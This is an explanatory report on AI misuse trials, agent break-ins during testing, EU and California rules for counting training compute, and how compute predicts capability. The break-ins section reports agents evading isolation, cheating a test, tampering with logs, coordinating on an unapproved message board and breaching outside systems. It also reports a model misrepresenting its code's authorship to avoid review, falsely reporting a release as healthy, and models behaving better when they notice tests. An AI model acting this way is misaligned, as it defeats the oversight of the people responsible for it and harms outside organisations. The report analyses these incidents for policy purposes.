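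One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills such as recognising healthy cells that people learn by watching and practising. Another is that the models gave bad advice. They often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that their answers often "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American research institute, later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent errors, as Homeland Security News Wire reported. If the main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, better chatbots may help little, but if it was bad advice, the result could no longer hold for the next generation of models.

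The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly. It was harder in other ways, because they had no one to ask for help and could work only in four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra, like Narayanan and Kapoor, treats information as a small part of what an attack requires.

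### Experts, hackers and newer models

Results from computer-based tests are more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory trial with a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biological computer tasks as novices with only the internet. On a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%, Hindustan Times reported. The novices would apparently have scored higher if they had simply copied the models' answers. People can fail to use much of a model's ability, but they may use more of it as they gain practice or as models need less guidance.

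A hacking trial found much the same pattern as the laboratory trial. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave security challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI models. On the easiest complete attack, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. Among technically trained participants, the difference was 5 points. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody managed the harder attacks with or without AI. AI helped most at the start, when novices were getting oriented.

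Unlike the biologists, participants in the hacking trial had to deal with refusals. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up questions. The trial measured the models with their safeguards in place, so it probably understates how much the same models could help someone who had removed the safeguards. In RAND's recent tests of open-weight models, which Guerra describes, removing the safeguards was cheap and fairly easy.

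Both trials used models from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of a newer model, Mythos 5, and covers more capable users. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged the model just short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic gave general customers a version with extra safeguards and gave a small number of vetted partners a less restricted one.

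In a defensive exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the others were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three teams with a plant disease expert. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

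These results are hard to compare with those of the laboratory trial. Six teams are very few, and since every team had the model, the time saved is only the graders' estimate. In another exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic says it could not test experimentally whether the designs would work. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners could do in the laboratory, whereas Anthropic's graders assessed plans by people who already knew a lot of biology. The models could easily be of great use to such people and of little use to beginners.

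Anthropic was also judging its own product. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of its similar assessment of the next model, recommended that Anthropic run larger tests with human participants and commission independent assessments. A proper trial with experts would have to account for large differences in their skill. One commenter discussing the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* suggested that randomising about 100 experts would probably be enough.

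Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial comparable to that of Hong and colleagues with 2026 models. In November 2026 Reflection said its own laboratory trials were at an early stage. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* explains that part of the delay arises because rigorous long-term studies do not fit companies' release schedules and skilled staff are harder to find than funding. It calls for a new randomised trial every six months. Until that happens, regulators will have to judge new models less precisely than the older ones that trials have carefully measured.

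The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research on how militants of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices. This is plainly misuse, but the militants may already have had a manual, so it isn't yet evidence that the chatbots added to the existing risk. Because the militants used five rival products, stricter rules at one company would probably have made little difference.

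### Break-ins during testing

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out a task over many steps, for example by running programs. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, working as agents, could exploit security flaws, and had set up controls to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls, compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

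*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators learned during a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. The Irish Times reported that about 700 of them worked together on the attack.

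The agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a by-product of their effort to score well on a test. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack the company, and there was no malicious user. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to cheat throughout the test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, even attempting to tamper with logs.

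Several human decisions made the incident possible. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards, and its shared infrastructure had flaws they could exploit. The company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report adds that the guardrails on its public products, which OpenAI had not used in the tests, would have recognised the incident as unsafe.

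But carelessness explains only part of the incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the research environment more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends. To address both failures, OpenAI plans to tighten network security, monitor the agents' written reasoning more closely, respond better to incidents and change how it trains its models.

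The outside investigation could not determine where the behaviour came from. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the behaviour had begun two months earlier. METR has since called for independent investigations to establish, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If training rewarded cheating, the model could also cheat in products that have nothing to do with hacking. If the behaviour arose only under the unusual conditions of this test, better isolation may solve most of the problem.

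On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, some as far back as April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. As in the OpenAI case, the breaches happened in testing, without a malicious customer, but they depended on a set-up mistake. A model in a misconfigured test can end up attacking real machines while doing just what the testers asked, so these breaches are weaker evidence that models tend to stray from their instructions than the OpenAI case, where the agents' actions conflicted with their assigned tasks.

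Evidence also comes from ordinary work, where nobody had asked for an attack. Anthropic's June report describes mistakes Mythos 5 made during internal use. In one case, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, it reported that a new software release was healthy without checking properly. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity suggested it registered them as transgressions at the time. The company still rated the overall risk from such behaviour as very low. None of these examples is nearly as serious as a break-in, but they can't be explained by a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

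### Model or surroundings?

The break-ins required both a capable model and a faulty set-up. A model from 2023 could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had put it in the same leaky test environment. The attack would also have failed if the barriers around the new model had held. The incident therefore partly supports both the view that the danger lies in the model and the view that it lies in the model's surroundings.

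The comparison with older technology supports the first group. Companies have always had badly secured research networks, but ordinary software running on one doesn't search for a way out. A security gap matters much more when the software behind it probes for gaps. That is a marginal risk in the plain sense of the term, although it falls outside Kapoor and colleagues' definition because nobody intended harm.

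Those who blame the surroundings can answer that the conditions were unusual, because the agents were assigned hacking tasks and had weaker safeguards than the public gets. A customer's chatbot operates under very different conditions. No one has published a count of similar tests that ended without trouble, so the incidents show that such break-ins can happen but not how often to expect them.

That answer is only partly reassuring, because some of the unusual conditions are hard to avoid. To find out whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, and a model that refuses every request will reveal very little. Anthropic likewise used a version of Mythos 5 without the usual refusals for many of its biological tests. Laws that require developers to test for dangerous abilities will therefore create more opportunities for this kind of accident. That risk is a good reason to regulate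 how developers run the tests, but not to stop testing.

The misuse trials give only limited support to the claim that models are inherently dangerous. The 2025 models gave beginners modest help at best, and the more alarming judgements about newer models and expert users are based on small exercises. The case for duties before release is stronger for accidents, because rules for customers could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

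It is less clear that training compute would have identified the risk. OpenAI describes the research model mainly responsible as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models. If "scale" refers to training compute, a threshold would have treated the two alike, so it could not have shown which model was likely to break out of OpenAI's tests, though it could have required OpenAI to secure them.

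## How training compute is counted

Training compute has a fairly exact meaning, whereas "scale", the word OpenAI used to compare its research model with GPT-5.6 Sol, can mean several things. For many models, anyone who knows the number of parameters and the amount of training text can roughly estimate the total compute. Counting is harder when training has several stages or involves more than one model, because someone has to decide what to include.

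### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training makes two passes through the model for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The computer multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter.

In the backward pass, the computer works out how to improve the prediction. At each layer of the model it calculates how the error would change if the parameters were slightly different, so that it can adjust them. It also calculates how the error would change if the numbers entering the layer were different, so that it can repeat the process for the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter. Adding the two passes gives the usual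 formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calculates its compute totals this way. Researchers still use the factor of six, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict how models improve with scale.

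The European Commission (2025) recommends the same formula in its July guidelines on which developers must follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Every pass through the same text counts. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. The number of parameters alone does not determine training compute. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than a model six times its size, because its developer used 11 times as much text.

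Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but took much less compute. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that its developer divided much of it into separate sub-networks and that each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those do any arithmetic, so they are the ones to put into the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is:

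6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is therefore a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure, and put the model well over the threshold.

The formula also works in reverse. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters. Gerke, in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, puts the active parameters at about 49 billion. To reach the EU threshold, Mistral would have needed to train it on this many tokens:

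10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13, or 34 trillion

The model card lists about 52 billion active parameters, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. That lowers the amount of training data needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations to 32 trillion tokens. Both this figure and the earlier, higher one are realistic, since two of the small models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens. The company's documents do not state how Large 4 is classified under EU rules, news.at reports, and the classification cannot be determined from the number of parameters alone.

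The formula is least accurate for training on long passages. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a passage with one another, and attention takes more computation per token as the passage gets longer. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at typically less than 10% of total compute for the models it covers. To address the problem, the Commission limits the formula to "large" models, meaning those with significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. But even for a passage of a million tokens, a twelfth is only about 83,000, and language models easily exceed that because they have hundreds of millions of parameters or more. The Commission cites a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which compares the twelfth with the width of the model's layers, usually a few thousand numbers. The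 Commission seems to have confused this width with the number of parameters. A developer that trained mostly on very long passages could meet the condition as written and still report a total that is much too low.

### Counting from the chips

A developer can also start from the hardware. The European Commission gives this formula:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's maximum rate of calculation. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves during training, and it is always well below 100%.

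Meta published both the number of training tokens and the chip time for Llama 3.1 405B, so the two methods can be compared. It reported about 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, those chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to cross the American threshold. To match the 3.8 × 10^25 from the first formula, they must have averaged about 35% of peak speed. Meta reported 38% to 43%, which would give 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25, so the two methods agree to within about 25%. The difference could come from hours lost to faults and restarts.

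An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. For Llama, a guess of 30% gives 3.3 × 10^25 and a guess of 50% gives 5.5 × 10^25. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, which for Llama would give a figure about 45% higher than the first formula does. The guess doesn't affect Llama's legal status, since all these estimates are above the EU threshold and below the American one. For a model trained with a quarter of the chip time, the same guesses would give 8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, which are on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

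Peak speed can also mislead, because most recent chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic and reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main run. An analyst who multiplied the chip's 8-bit speed by a typical utilisation of 40% would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the figure calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens. The Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, regardless of precision. This stops developers from discounting 8-bit operations, but outsiders still have to guess how fast the chips ran.

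### What goes into the total

Both formulas were simple to apply when nearly all the compute went into one long run. A developer may now spend large amounts on producing training data, on reinforcement learning and on larger models that teach smaller ones. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission's general rule is that developers should count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then makes a number of exceptions:

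| Compute spent on | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
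| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Testing the model, including attempts to break its safeguards | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Some of the exceptions are easy to defend. If safety tests counted, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to run fewer. Failed experiments may teach the staff a great deal, but nothing from them goes into the finished model. The Commission does not specifically mention large training runs that fail. If the developer discards the parameters and starts again, the exception for lessons learnt by humans probably covers the failed run. If the developer continues from parameters saved partway through, the compute used to produce them should count, as it does for any other parameters a developer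 builds on.

In the Commission's example for synthetic data (training material that a model has produced), a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find those ten. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter instead of the six needed for training, but the model that generates the data is often much larger than the one trained on it.

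The EU's counting rules give strange results for distillation, in which one model is trained on the output of another. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens and trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on them. Writing the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22, so 8.6 × 10^23 counts towards the EU threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama is left out. If the developer trained the same small model on the same tokens, but somebody else had already generated and published them, the count would fall to 4.8 × 10^22.

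The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. It gives no reason for excluding the compute used to train the teacher model. Counting all of that compute would give almost any distilled model a very large total, even a very weak one, and would count the same training run again for every student. But part of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training, so the exclusion does not fit easily with the general rule.

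The formula is slightly different for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides a common version of this training into three steps. The model first writes several answers to each prompt, which takes two operations per parameter per token. A reference model then processes those answers, which takes another two. Updating the model's parameters using the answers takes the usual six, for a total of ten operations per parameter for every token the model writes.

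Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters writes 16 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of a million prompts during training. That comes to 160 billion tokens and about 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of what DeepSeek-V3 needed for pre-training. A programme fifty times as large would need nearly as much compute as that pre-training. The parameter updates clearly count under the guidelines. The Commission doesn't mention the answers generated during training, but its general rule and its treatment of discarded data both suggest that they count too.

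Training after release could decide close cases. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that three weeks of reinforcement learning followed the October preview, and that Mistral had trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If Mistral used all of them for the whole three weeks at 20% utilisation, it added about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. It may well have used far fewer chips. In the EU, that work counts as part of the same model even though customers already had access to the preview. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines are explicit that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. A developer can therefore cross the threshold months after release, and the Commission expects it to keep track of the model's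 total compute for as long as development continues.

California's SB 53 similarly requires a developer to count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, but its definition has no list like the Commission's and doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs. Two honest developers could therefore train identical models and report different totals.

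### When another company modifies the model

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. If each had to add the original developer's compute to its own, a hospital that fine-tuned Llama for an afternoon would be counted as having used more than 10^25 FLOP. To avoid this, the Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company's duties as a provider then apply only to the modification.

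If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model classified as posing systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

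The rule has odd results for very large models. A third of Llama's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify Llama without reaching the limit, while a company that used the same amount to train its own model would exceed the EU threshold. A company that modified Llama without knowing its total would have a limit almost four times lower, so it would benefit from finding out the total.

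Few modifications come close to these amounts, given Heim and Koessler's figure of about 1% for typical fine-tuning. Many companies use even less compute by freezing the original parameters and training only a small set of new ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the high threshold as a way to support innovation, since it spares most companies that adapt a model from a provider's obligations.

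*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) raises doubts about the one-third rule. It reports that institutions have quickly made a material difference to the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third rule is only an indication of that, and the Commission says it will always need to look at individual cases. A company that removed a model's safeguards with a few hours of training could therefore still face questions from the Commission, though its compute use would not prompt them.

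California has no equivalent fraction. SB 53 appears to count a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Under that reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model is not a frontier developer. If a model was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a company that modifies it could become a provider in the EU by using more than 5 × 10^25 operations, but would need to use more than 10^26 to become a frontier developer in California.

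### Who can check the figure

The developer has the best information about training compute because it knows the model's design and has records of every run. The Commission asks it to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. A developer that has to notify the Commission must report the estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%, so a developer could report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

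A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used and for how long. But the same chips can train a model, test it or run an experiment that fails, and in the EU only some of that work counts toward the model's training compute. The Commission's exceptions may be sensible, but they mean an auditor needs to know what each job was for as well as how long it ran.

Regulators can demand the developer's records. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered training data and copyright. The article mentions no request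 for compute figures. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. That would show what the model can do, but an evaluator cannot work out from a finished model how many tokens its developer used to train it.

People outside the company that developed a model have to estimate its training compute. Developers have not officially published exact totals for proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Digital Magazin. When a developer does publish the number of parameters and tokens, an outside estimate can be quite close, but it isn't always. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training many public models, allows for a factor of 5 to 12, depending on the model's architecture, instead of the 6 in the standard formula.

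When the developer publishes only the hardware, the range of estimates is much wider. For Mistral Large 4, training on 3,800 chips for 30 days at 25% utilisation would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and training for 120 days at 50% would take about 5 × 10^25. If Mistral trained the model with 8-bit numbers, the upper figure could double to nearly 10^26. An outsider who knows only the type and number of chips therefore cannot tell whether the model is below the EU threshold or close to the American one.

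In the public argument about thresholds, David Sacks's training compute figure for the leading models and Sam McCandlish's for most of Anthropic's models differed by at least a factor of ten, though the two men may have had different models in mind. Anthropic could settle how much compute its own models used by publishing the parameters, tokens and chip-hours for each, as Meta did for Llama.

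## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

Even an exact count of training compute is useful to a regulator only if it indicates what the model can do. For some years it predicted capability fairly well, because developers who trained similar models with more compute reliably got better ones. It has become a less reliable predictor since late 2024, as developers have found more ways to improve a model without a larger training run.

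### From compute to loss

Developers judge pre-training by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. It falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and data, and researchers call the formulas that describe this pattern scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

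L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A ÷ N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B ÷ D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, later found that other values fitted the data better, so calculations with the original estimates are only illustrations.

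If a developer divides its compute between parameters and data in the best possible way, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 for 10^25 FLOP and about 1.80 for 10^26. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, which is the part above E. These gains are small but regular, so a developer can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a very large one before training it.

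Dividing compute poorly between parameters and data wastes some of it. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on most tests. The formula gives losses of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. That difference is slightly larger than the reduction from raising compute from 10^25 to 10^26, so two models trained with the same compute can differ noticeably even before post-training.

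### From loss to dangerous abilities

Loss is an average over all the test text, very little of which concerns viruses or computer break-ins. A particular dangerous ability can therefore stay the same when loss falls, or improve a great deal when loss hardly changes.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When the company started using a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Nobody could have guessed from those percentages that one model would be a pleasant chatbot and another would do original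 mathematics. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more big changes at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Long tasks partly explain why abilities can seem to arrive suddenly. Heim and Koessler point out that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as an exactly right answer in mathematics. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 170. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Steady improvement at each step would therefore look like a sudden jump to anyone counting only completed attacks. On some other tasks, performance fell as models got larger, though on some of these it rose again with further scaling.

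Whether an ability becomes a risk also depends on who wants to use it and how good the defences are. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and they concede that none of these correlations is perfect. The errors can add up. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and the errors at each stage were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. Differences in compute would then account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk.

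Some risks may even fall as training compute rises. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki with loss figures for Anthropic's models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour have been lower in models with larger pre-training: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they notice a test.

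### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses and still think compute is the best starting point, mainly because it correlates with capabilities. It is also useful that compute can be measured early and easily. Developers have to estimate it to plan their budgets, so they can protect an expensive run against theft from the first day. A company might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark to avoid regulation without making the model much weaker, but using less compute with the same methods would normally produce a worse model.

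Models that use more training compute also cost more to train. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25, so a high threshold leaves out most start-ups and universities. This advantage fades as chips improve. They estimated that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which would cut the $70 million to about $18 million in four years.

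Their claim that outsiders can verify compute is weaker, because regulators could build ways to do this but mostly haven't yet. Cloud companies can report a customer's chip use without seeing its data or code. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), no regulator in the EU, the US or the UK had an independent technical way to check developers' figures. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. A customer can also split a run among several providers.

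Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter and usually choose safeguards based on evaluations. A few precautions could apply before evaluation, provided the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary. They compare this approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create. A platform that large may be harmless, but it is worth checking. They would not use compute at all to decide who must comply with rules on copyright, privacy or discrimination in hiring, because small models can also cause problems in these areas.

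Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, defends thresholds mainly by criticising the alternative of relying only on tests for dangerous abilities. It argues that every new model would then need expensive tests, including thousands of models that nobody seriously suspects of being dangerous. Many start-ups could not afford this, though the largest companies could. It also argues that new dangers will probably show up first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. Much of the case for compute thresholds depends on this factual claim.

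### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better model designs, data selection or training methods allow the same performance with fewer operations. Estimates of the rate vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a nearly threefold improvement a year. A later estimate, based on benchmark scores instead of loss, is about sixfold a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher estimated 16- to 60-fold a year.

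The choice of estimate matters a good deal for a law with a fixed number in it. This is what would happen to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

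Even at the lowest rate, the compute needed for the ability would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over two years. The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that anyone with a single A100, an old chip, could reproduce a leading model from three years earlier. Running at full speed, the chip could perform the required 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks. Sixty-fold gains may well have occurred over a short period, but they can hardly continue for three years.

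The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher looked at how little compute later developers need to match an ability that somebody has already achieved. They can learn from a stronger model's output, which makes catching up much easier than getting there first. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of what developers gain from post-training. The higher figures are less certain, but they are more relevant to a regulator who wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will spread to smaller companies.

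The gain from new methods also depends on the scale of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues repeated several well-known improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, although Ho and colleagues' rate implied about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer architecture, whose advantage grows with compute. If they are right, small developers benefit less from new methods than the average rate suggests, and legislators cannot use a single yearly figure to decide how fast to lower a threshold.

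Heim and Koessler call gains in efficiency natural progress, as distinct from deliberate evasion. The difference may matter when a regulator considers a penalty, but it doesn't change how dangerous a model below the threshold is.

### Learning from a stronger model

When a model is trained by distillation, its own training compute no longer predicts what it can do, because a small model can learn in a short run what a larger teacher model learned in a long one. The EU's counting rules leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

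Reports from 2024 suggest how much a leading company may gain from using a large model to train a smaller one. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, Anthropic finished training its large Claude 3.5 Opus but chose not to release it, and instead used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats this account and offers a commercial reason. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, and a company that can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one has little reason to sell the expensive version. The smaller model's own training compute is then a poor guide to what it can do. Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus, on a number of benchmarks.

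A compute threshold can still work in such a case if the teacher is above it and the law covers models that a developer keeps for its own use. It works much less well if a different company trains a student on the teacher's answers, since that company may never do a training run close to the threshold.

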